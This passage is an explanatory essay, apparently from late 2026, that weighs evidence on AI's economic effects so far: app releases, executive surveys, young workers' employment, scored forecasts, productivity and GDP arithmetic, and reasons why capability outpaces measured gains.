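More new software is reaching the public. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. After years of decline, monthly additions to Google's Play Store rose from about 42,000 in January 2025 to 60,000. The number of new extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from its 2023 level. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in use of the new software. They added up the ratings or downloads that each month's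 new apps or extensions received in their first three months. The totals were flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome.

Most of the extra apps seem to have found almost no users. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps aren't meeting specialised needs either, which slightly overstates the evidence. If the number of new apps a month had doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, the number with at least ten ratings would still have risen from 10,500 to 14,000. Three months is also a short time for an app to find users. And app stores don't include the programs that firms write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit to other industries.

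### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, reports a survey of executives about AI's effects on their firms. Teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia asked executives in their own countries the same questions, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. People Matters, a trade publication, puts the number of respondents at nearly 6,000. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of firms reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported none on labour productivity. Another summary of the paper states only that over 80% reported no effect on either.

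Executives may have trouble noticing small effects. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all. If a firm's staff use AI for 5.7% of their hours, the American average in mid-2025, and save a fifth of that time, productivity would rise by about 1%. A gain that small is hard to distinguish from the effect of a good month for orders. The survey is therefore strong evidence against large effects in most firms but weak evidence against small ones.

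Executives at typical American firms were more optimistic in another survey, reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026). They said AI had raised productivity, more through new products and higher demand than through cost cutting. The gains the researchers could measure were smaller than the ones executives perceived, and programmers in METR's first trial had likewise overestimated how much AI helped them. The researchers' underlying paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found little sign that AI would soon reduce total employment, though larger companies expected to cut staff and smaller ones to add some. Routine clerical jobs were already declining relative to skilled technical ones.

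The surveys don't record what executives expected three years earlier, so they can't show whether AI's effects came later than executives had predicted. Yotzov and colleagues did collect forecasts for the next three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The forecasts run to around the end of 2028. A productivity gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percent a year, so effects could stay very small until then and still match what executives predicted.

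### The dispute over young workers

The strongest evidence that AI has changed employment concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that stayed in the data for the whole period. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using earlier ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks, and split them into fifths.

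Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19

so young workers in exposed occupations had 19% fewer jobs than if employment there had kept pace. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The headline figure in the study's first version, from August 2025, was 13%, but it can't be compared directly with the new figure of 19%. The 13% came from a statistical model that allowed for each firm's overall fortunes, so that a firm cutting staff of every kind wouldn't count as evidence about AI. The 19% is a simple comparison of totals, and on that measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months. The researchers say they now prefer the simple measure because it requires no modelling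 choices. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the new version, they also acknowledge that the results that allow for firms' fortunes have become more sensitive to how they set up the model, though these results still point in the same direction. The 19% is more reliable as a description of what happened at these firms than as a measure of AI's effect.

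Several details do point towards AI. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals or resignations. It appears in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. It remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computing jobs, where hiring surged during the pandemic and then fell. It has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing is a less convincing explanation.

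Other evidence points away from AI as the cause. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had at times diverged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, though the gap was back to roughly its earlier level by November 2022. The gap also shrinks when the researchers control for education. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, so a weak market for new graduates would look much like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may have caused that weakness, since it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, but their data can't separate the two explanations.

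The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. ADP's clients in the sample are bigger than the average firm, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to government records that show a similar raw pattern by age and industry. A Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) review cites other studies that found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain from 2022. If hiring weakened before December 2022, ChatGPT can't have started the decline.

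Danish records offer a more direct test, because they allow a comparison between firms that adopted generative AI and firms that didn't. Karger and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but no clear link to whether a worker's own firm had adopted AI. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect a steeper decline at the firms that use it. The lack of a clear link is the most serious evidence against the AI explanation.

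Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't doesn't settle the question, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several problems with it. Firms that adopt AI may be growing faster anyway, which would hide any jobs it removes. Surveys may record adoption inaccurately, as the conflicting American figures suggest. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may stop hiring trainees because it expects to need fewer, or it may lose work to competitors that use AI. Either way, AI would reduce hiring at firms that don't use it, so the comparison would show little difference. But these explanations also make the hypothesis that AI reduces hiring harder to test, because a decline at either kind of firm would then fit it.

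Davis (2026) compared jobs and pay in the sectors most exposed to AI with those in the rest of the American economy. Karger and colleagues report that Davis found slower employment growth in the exposed sectors since late 2022, but no fall in wages. This seems to count against AI as the cause, because a drop in demand for workers would normally push down pay. But average pay can rise because a sector employs fewer beginners, who earn the least, and firms are usually slower to cut pay than to stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found a change in employment but not in base pay, so the two studies agree more than they conflict on this point.

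Gimbel and colleagues (2025) examined whether the American workforce as a whole was shifting between more and less exposed occupations, and found the mix broadly stable. That is compatible with the ADP results, in which employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% overall. Young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. If they made up a hypothetical 3% of it, a 19% shortfall among them would equal about 0.6% of all jobs, and some of the people not hired would have found work elsewhere. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole.

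## Economic predictions and the national figures

Whether AI's economic effects have fallen short of predictions depends on which predictions are used. Those small and mixed effects on employment would not surprise an economist who expected no measurable effect before 2027, but they would surprise someone who expected mass unemployment by now.

The table below lists nine well-known predictions. Four come from economists: Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries; the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania; and the bank Goldman Sachs. Three come from the heads of two AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The other two are older. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated how many jobs computers could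 take over, and in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, made a prediction about radiologists.

| Source | Prediction | Due | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity | About 2034 | Not yet due |
| OECD (2025) | AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries | About 2035 | Not yet due |
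| Penn Wharton (2025) | AI raises productivity and GDP by 1.5% | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Goldman Sachs (2024) | AI starts to have a measurable effect on US GDP | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman (January 2025) | The first AI agents may join the workforce and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Agents in use, but most firms reported no effect |
| Amodei (March 2025) | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Probably missed for software as a whole |
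| Amodei (May 2025) | AI could push unemployment to 10–20% | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Hinton (2016) | AI does better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Missed as a forecast about jobs |
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | 47% of American jobs are at high risk of automation | No date | Can't be scored |

None of the economists' forecasts is due yet. People who build AI made all the predictions that have come due, and the economy fell at least partly short of each one. But these nine aren't a fair sample, because people remember and repeat company leaders' boldest statements. A list of famous predictions may therefore make technologists as a group look like worse forecasters than they are.

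### What the forecasters had in mind

Acemoglu reached his low figure by multiplying two estimates. He thought that within ten years firms would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%:

0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.007

That is a gain of 0.7% over a decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. According to the Richmond Fed, he reasoned from the kinds of task that current models are meant to perform, so his forecast could fail just because later models can do more. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study of young workers, told the Richmond Fed that AI is creating the potential for massive productivity gains. That claim gives no date by which the gains should appear, so nobody can score it.

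The OECD's upper estimate is almost nineteen times Acemoglu's, partly because the OECD forecast labour productivity and Acemoglu forecast total factor productivity. Penn Wharton's estimate of 1.5% by 2035 works out to about 0.15 percentage points a year, and the effect fades after that. Karger and colleagues report that in Penn Wharton's model, AI adds less than 0.04 points a year to productivity growth in the long run.

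Goldman Sachs had predicted a delay. In 2023 the bank estimated that generative AI could raise labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year over ten years. A year later Joseph Briggs, who co-wrote the report, said the forecast assumed no boost before 2027, since only about 5% of companies were using the technology in regular production. Most chief executives in the surveys he had seen expected a significant effect in three to ten years, and very few expected one sooner. Weak productivity effects in 2024 and 2025 fit these predictions. But Briggs didn't say how large an effect would have to be to count as measurable, so even in 2028 people may disagree about whether he was right.

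The first part of Altman's prediction came true in at least one trade, because AI agents that write code were in wide use by the end of 2025. The second part looks wrong for most companies, given that 89% of firms in the four-country survey of executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. But Altman said only that agents "may" have this effect, and he didn't say in how many companies.

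Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in a year, but he didn't say whose code. In October 2025 he claimed that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and some of its customers. The prediction is very unlikely to have come true for software in general. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024, so the share would have had to triple in nine months. The prediction also concerns adoption rather than economic effect.

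Amodei's warning about unemployment allowed up to five years. In July 2026, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) described American unemployment as moderate by historical standards in a Federal Reserve staff note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. Unemployment would have to rise a long way by 2030 for the warning to come true, but Amodei said only that AI *could* cause this. He gave no probability, so the forecast can't be given a Brier score whatever happens.

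Hinton advised that people stop training as radiologists, saying it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. American hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and in 2025 training programmes offered a record number of places. That year Hinton said he had been talking only about reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software can now match radiologists at spotting some conditions, so his forecast was more accurate about what the technology could do than about employment, but his advice depended on both.

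Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of the share of jobs exposed to automation. They rated how easily computers could take over each occupation, and wrote that this might happen over some unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". The figure wasn't a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear, though many people have since quoted it as one. The fact that those jobs still exist therefore doesn't refute it.

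### Output per hour

Productivity growth in the United States has picked up. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, with output up 3.7% and hours worked almost flat. A single quarter's figure means little, and the second quarter's was revised from 1.4% to 2.1%. Productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

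| Period | Average growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1996–2004 (business sector) | 3.3% a year |
| 2005–2022 (business sector) | 1.5% a year |
| Recent average (business sector) | 2.5% a year |
| 2007–2019 (excluding farms) | 1.5% a year |
| Since the end of 2019 (excluding farms) | 2.2% a year |

The figures for the business sector come from the San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) and the others from The Tribune. Even if AI added 1.3 percentage points, the OECD's highest estimate, to the old growth rate of 1.5%, productivity would grow by 2.8% a year, more slowly than during the computer and internet boom.

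Much of the evidence is against crediting AI with the recent improvement in productivity. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that the pickup mostly came before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far. Productivity grew 2.1% over the past year, no faster than its average since 2019. If AI had begun to add a lot, growth would likely have risen above that average, unless something else was slowing it.

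Soto and colleagues compared productivity growth across industries grouped by exposure to AI. Information, finance and professional services were in the most exposed group, while construction and transport were among the least exposed. Productivity seems to grow faster in the exposed industries, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady over time. The gap already existed before 2022, and it would be better evidence for an effect of AI if it had widened after that.

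Changes in who is working can also raise average output per hour. Mint points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. If one worker in a hundred produces half as much per hour as each of the others and then leaves, the average rises by about 0.5%, although nobody has become more productive.

Firms can also raise output per hour by giving each worker more equipment. Economists separate this from other gains with a simple equation:

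growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + α × growth in capital per hour

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. If α is 0.4 and capital per hour of work rises by 5%, output per hour rises by 2% even if production methods don't improve.

This appears to be a large part of what has happened. In May 2026 the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* compared labour productivity with the bank's adjusted series for total factor productivity. The two moved together for most of the period just after the pandemic, but labour productivity then pulled ahead as investment in AI surged. The bank's researchers used a statistical model that sorts the past 70 years into periods of high and low productivity growth. The model put the chance that the economy was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 at 57% based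 on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity.

The lower figure doesn't rule out a boom, because economists usually recognise productivity booms late. In the 1990s labour productivity also pulled ahead first. When the San Francisco Fed ran its model on data only up to 1997, the result was much less clear than it is now, even though the data included revisions made later. The model couldn't confidently identify that boom while it was under way, so it might miss the start of another. But labour productivity would also pull ahead if firms had bought a lot of equipment and got little from it.

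### From minutes saved to national productivity

The rough calculation made earlier for a single firm also works for the whole country. At 5.7% of working hours, the American share in mid-2025, the average worker uses generative AI for about 137 minutes of a 40-hour week. Suppose again that each hour of use saves a fifth, or 12 minutes. The average worker then gains about 27 minutes a week, and if everyone fills that time with equally useful work, national output per hour rises by

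0.057 × 0.20 ≈ 0.011

or 1.1%. But that is the total gain since people began to use generative AI. In late 2024, when the share of hours was 4.1%, the same calculation gives about 0.8%. AI's contribution to *growth* over that period is the difference, or about 0.3 percentage points. Mint makes the same calculation with gains of 15% to 30%, taken from a review of studies in real workplaces, and gets 0.25 to 0.5 points.

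Mint considers its estimate almost certainly too high, because it assumes that people use all the time they save productively. Some take a longer break, and others spend the time correcting poor AI output. If half the saved time were lost this way, the contribution would fall from 0.3 points to about 0.15. However, the data predate the agents of 2026. A worker who starts an agent and turns to something else may gain far more than 12 minutes from an hour of AI use, and a survey of hours would barely capture that gain.

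If each hour of AI use saves a fifth of an hour, AI's share of working hours must rise by five points a year to add one point to annual productivity growth. The recorded rise was 1.6 points. The OECD's lowest estimate would require a rise of about two points a year, the bank's 1.5-point estimate about 7.5, and Acemoglu's forecast about a third of a point. By this rough calculation, AI was ahead of Acemoglu's forecast by mid-2025 and a little behind the OECD's lowest estimate. Nobody can confirm this from the national accounts, because an effect of 0.3 points is smaller than many of the revisions to them.

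### How building data centres raises GDP

AI has already had a visible effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, because companies are spending so much on the buildings and computers that run it. Economists add up GDP from spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

A data centre counts as investment when a company builds it, even if nobody uses it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company spends $10 billion on one, of which $4 billion goes to American builders and software firms and $6 billion to foreign chip makers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports, which are subtracted from GDP, rise by $6 billion, so American GDP rises by $4 billion.

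The boost to growth lasts only as long as investment keeps rising. If the company builds an identical data centre the following year, the new centre adds another $4 billion to GDP, but GDP is no higher than the year before. Productivity gains from using AI would work differently, since a bank that has learned to do more with the same staff can keep producing more every year.

The latest figures show how strong the investment boom is. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that the government raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because of investment in AI infrastructure and software. Growth in the second quarter had been 2.2%. In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment had grown at a rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%, according to Boston 25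 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). If such equipment made up 2% of GDP, which is only a round number for illustration, it would have added

0.02 × 37.4 ≈ 0.75

percentage points to the growth rate. But much of it comes from abroad. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that a surge in imports of computer chips and similar goods held growth down in the same quarter. Consumer spending also grew at a rate of 3.8%, so AI wasn't the only source of growth.

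Forecasters had expected growth of 3% for that quarter, so the economy beat their forecast even before the revision. Revising a quarter's annualized growth rate by 0.9 points changes GDP by about 0.2%. That is most of what AI might add to productivity in a year, on the rough calculation above, which is why economists have trouble finding the effect.

Estimates of how much growth comes from AI investment vary with what the researcher counts. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist cited by Mint, attributed about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related investment. Calculations of this kind overstate the effect because they don't deduct imported equipment. Soto and colleagues tried to allow for imports. They found that software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment together contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but that the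 drag from trade offset much of this contribution in quarters when imports jumped. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed include research and development instead of power facilities, according to the Richmond Fed. All these categories also include items unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers.

A 90% share also doesn't mean that growth would have been close to zero without AI, because the builders, electricity and borrowed money used for data centres might have gone into something else. Rainey says that data centres squeezed out home building, which fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates for the same fall. The two explanations could both be right if heavy borrowing by technology companies helped keep interest rates up, but neither report shows that it did.

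Carollo and colleagues found that the boom had also raised headline inflation, because demand from data centres pushed up the prices of memory chips and other components. Goldman Sachs's date of 2027 was for gains from using AI, and Briggs had already described the investment boom as groundwork for them. The date would have been too late if the forecast had been for any effect on GDP at all.

### Revenue grew faster than enthusiasts expected

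Forecasts of AI companies' revenue are the clearest case of economic predictions that were too low. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above what the company took in that year.

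Respondents may have misread the question as asking about revenue for the whole of 2025, which would have lowered their answers. Epoch AI checked 33 written explanations. Nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year, while the other 22 were too vague to tell. The survey also supplied annualized figures as a starting point, so anyone who multiplied them by an expected growth rate would have avoided the problem.

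That starting point was itself out of date. The survey gave $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by the end of that year the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives

3 × $6.4 billion = $19.2 billion

which is still more than $11 billion too low. The old baseline therefore explains only a small part of the error. By Epoch AI's figures, revenue had in fact grown 4.8 times in a year, more than even these unusually optimistic respondents expected.

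This revenue growth counts against the claim that economic effects lagged behind predictions, at least as a general rule. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Customers who multiply their spending by almost five in a year presumably find the product useful. But revenue measures only what they pay, and a firm may pay for a tool before it knows whether the tool saves money. Even if it had all come from American customers, $30.4 billion would have been about 0.1% of American GDP, so revenue can double several times before it shows up in national growth.

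Respondents to the same survey overestimated what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.4% when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. A few respondents forecast more than 5%, some because they expected AI to disrupt the job market visibly enough to alarm people. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number, which is plausible because 1% and 2% both feel like "a little".

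### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Karger and colleagues collected the most detailed set of economic forecasts, from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 people who work on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and several hundred members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those who didn't, but adjusting the economists' results for experience and region made little difference.

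Each person forecast average US GDP growth with no assumption about AI, and also under the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. It takes days or months to finish research projects that used to take years, outperforms every freelance programmer and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The table gives the median forecasts with no assumption about AI and for the rapid scenario, and combines the two groups of AI experts.

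| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All four groups expected growth of about 2.5% a year to the end of the decade, which is higher than the 2.0% typical of official and private forecasts but close to recent history. They did not expect AI to stall. On average, economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario and 47% to a moderate one, in which robotaxis can already drive anywhere a person can. But they expected the economy to respond slowly, citing adoption lags, an ageing population, infrastructure bottlenecks and the history of earlier technologies.

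The first results are compatible with these forecasts. The government's first estimate of growth in 2025 was 2.2%, and growth in 2026 has been uneven but mostly respectable. The forecasts are for a five-year average, so it will be a long time before they can be scored. But a small effect so far does not fall short of what these respondents expected.

Even in the rapid scenario, in which AI could do most kinds of work, economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was only 3.5%, similar to American growth after the Second World War. They were very unsure about this, with median 10th and 90th percentiles of 1% and 7%. They forecast a more dramatic change in employment, expecting the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in the same scenario. They attributed about half of that decline, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI.

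### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Two people can forecast different growth because one expects more capable AI, or because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. Suppose two forecasters both expect growth of 3.5% if progress is rapid and 2.3% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.42% and 2.66%, a difference of 0.24 points. Now suppose that both give it a 14% chance and agree about growth without it, but one expects growth of 2.5% if it happens and the other 7%. Their overall forecasts differ by

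0.14 × (7 − 2.5) = 0.63

percentage points, although they agree completely about the future of AI.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in their respondents' long-run forecasts came from differing views of AI's economic effects. Respondents also differed more within each group than between groups, so the usual contrast between cautious economists and excited technologists is too simple.

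In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham, who compiled published forecasts of AI's economic impact, concluded instead that forecasters mostly agree on the economic logic and disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive. Published work partly supports this view. Acemoglu considered what AI could soon do to a small share of tasks, while Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which machines also take over research, so that growth speeds up. Karger and colleagues grant that such authors partly agree about the mechanisms but apply them to very different kinds of AI.

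The difference in method may explain much of the conflict. Economists who publish forecasts choose how capable to assume AI will be, so their assumptions differ widely. The survey gave everyone the same three scenarios, which removes most of those differences but probably not all. The scenarios run only to 2030, so two people who accept the same one can still imagine very different AI in 2050, and in the survey that would look like a disagreement about economics. The scenarios also describe what AI can do but not how widely people use it, so a forecaster who thinks hospitals and banks will take twenty years to adopt it would also seem to disagree about economic effects.

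The survey's finding is more useful for this dispute, because AI's capabilities have already advanced a good deal and economists still disagree about growth. If the finding is right, further benchmark records will do little to reduce that disagreement, and evidence about how firms use AI will do more.

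## Explanations of the gap between capability and economic effect

AI systems can prove hard theorems and write working programs, yet they have had little visible effect on national productivity. This fits the forecasts so far of economists who expected a slow response, but it is puzzling given what the systems can do. There are five main explanations for the gap. They could all be partly true, but they imply different lengths of delay.

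### Tests measure less than jobs require

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the work that is easiest to test is often the least like a real job, so a high benchmark score may be weak evidence that a system can do one. This difference between testable work and real jobs also helps explain why Acemoglu's forecast is so low. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, he distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers, where it may not be clear at first whether someone did well. He argues that without clear examples of success to learn from, AI can only imitate the average person.

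Reliability is another part of the problem. If a job has n steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the system gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing the job is pⁿ. For 20 steps,

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time would fail almost two-thirds of 20-step jobs. To finish 95% of them, it would have to get 99.7% of the steps right. This is also why a model's time horizon is much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. With 95% reliability per step, a system has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 13 steps, but an 80% chance of finishing one of about four.

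The calculation underestimates success if the system can correct its mistakes. Suppose it detects four out of five errors and retries those steps once. Its success rate per step rises from 95% to 98.8%, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 79%. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects got longer, so compounding errors can't be the whole explanation there.

If unreliability is the main obstacle, the delay could end quickly. When a system's error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, the longest job it can finish half the time grows from about 13 steps to 69. An employer might see years of unusable results before AI becomes good enough for many jobs at once, within a short period.

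### The remaining human steps limit output

Even a perfectly reliable system may do only part of a job. Suppose a job takes one hour, and AI does a share s of the work g times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − s hours and AI's part now takes s/g, so output per hour is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/g)

If AI does 30% of the work ten times as fast, output rises to 1 ÷ 0.73, or 1.37, times its previous level. If AI does that 30% instantly, output rises to 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, times its previous level. Better AI therefore adds little until it can take over other parts of the job. If it did 90% of the work ten times as fast, output would be more than five times as high. The formula fits the coding records, in which the amount of code written rose a lot but the amount of software released rose less.

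In the 1960s the economist William Baumol argued that industries with slow productivity growth, such as live music, take up a growing share of spending as other goods get cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this argument to AI and suggests that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

Coey (2025) illustrates the point with an economy that makes only code and housing, and whose customers always want equal amounts of both. It has 100 workers, who can each make one unit of either. At first, half write code and half build housing, so they make 50 units of each. As coding gets more productive, workers move into housing, until almost all of them are building and the economy makes nearly 100 units of each. Total output can therefore never more than double, however productive coding becomes.

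The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece by an Oxford academic, gives a rougher estimate. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by 20%. This assumes customers want twice as much law and banking. If they want the same mix of goods and services as before, the formula above gives a gain of 11%.

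#### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

The most detailed version of this argument is by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their model, a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They assume σ is below 1, which means that every task is essential. If machines did a share s of the economy's work infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

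(1 ÷ (1 − s)) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ)

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, an infinite amount of software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that our desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive.

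The result depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which AI does half of all paid work infinitely well. That work accounts for a third of GDP. With their preferred value of 0.3, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. With 0.5 it would rise by half, and with 0.75 it would more than triple. They assume that everyone else's work stays the same. If the people whom AI replaced moved into the remaining jobs, as the coders do in Coey's example, output would rise further.

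The share of work that AI can do is just as uncertain. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different inputs. Jones and Tonetti put Aghion and Bunel's result at 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, ten times Acemoglu's.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future economic growth. If AI continues the automation of the past 75 years, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. The American economy is already well short of the second path, which starts with 4.2% growth in 2020.

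They acknowledge a weakness in their historical evidence. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

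The main objection is that AI may soon take over the weak links too. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia at night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It also predicts general-purpose robots around the same time and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. These forecasts rely on METR's trend in software tasks and assume that physical work will follow it. There is little evidence for that assumption so far, since it is still disputed whether a robot can fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker.

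If weak links are the main cause of the delay, work that AI does well should get cheaper and make up a smaller share of spending, while the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and Jones thinks this effect explains why American hospitals employ more radiologists at higher pay, despite Hinton's advice to stop training them.

### A bottleneck that AI creates

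Frey argues that AI also adds a human step, because someone has to check its work. Earlier computing mostly avoided this problem. An article found online was the same as the one in the library, and a spreadsheet might contain wrong numbers but calculated correctly. AI makes mistakes that look plausible, so the person checking it needs the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this the "verification tax". The net saving is the time AI saves on a draft minus the time people spend checking it.

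In the earlier example, AI does 30% of an hour's work ten times as fast, which saves about 16 minutes. If checking its output takes 16 minutes, the saving disappears. Skipping the check can be worse. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency court motion with citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers found them before the firm did.

Frey supports his argument with two studies described earlier. AI helped customer-support workers, whose answers are fairly easy to judge, but slowed the experienced programmers in METR's first trial. Frey doesn't mention METR's second trial, in which programmers probably saved time. Checking can also come to take less human effort. A proof checker can verify millions of lines of mathematics, and at the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI came to review most of the code. But software can only check what someone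 has defined precisely, and few legal or medical judgements have a formal test.

The problem could get worse if firms hire fewer beginners because AI can write the first draft. Today's junior lawyers would be checking AI's work in ten years. If Frey is right, gains should come first where errors do little harm and are easy to find, and should reach the professions only after courts, insurers and regulators agree on who must check what.

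### Firms must reorganise first
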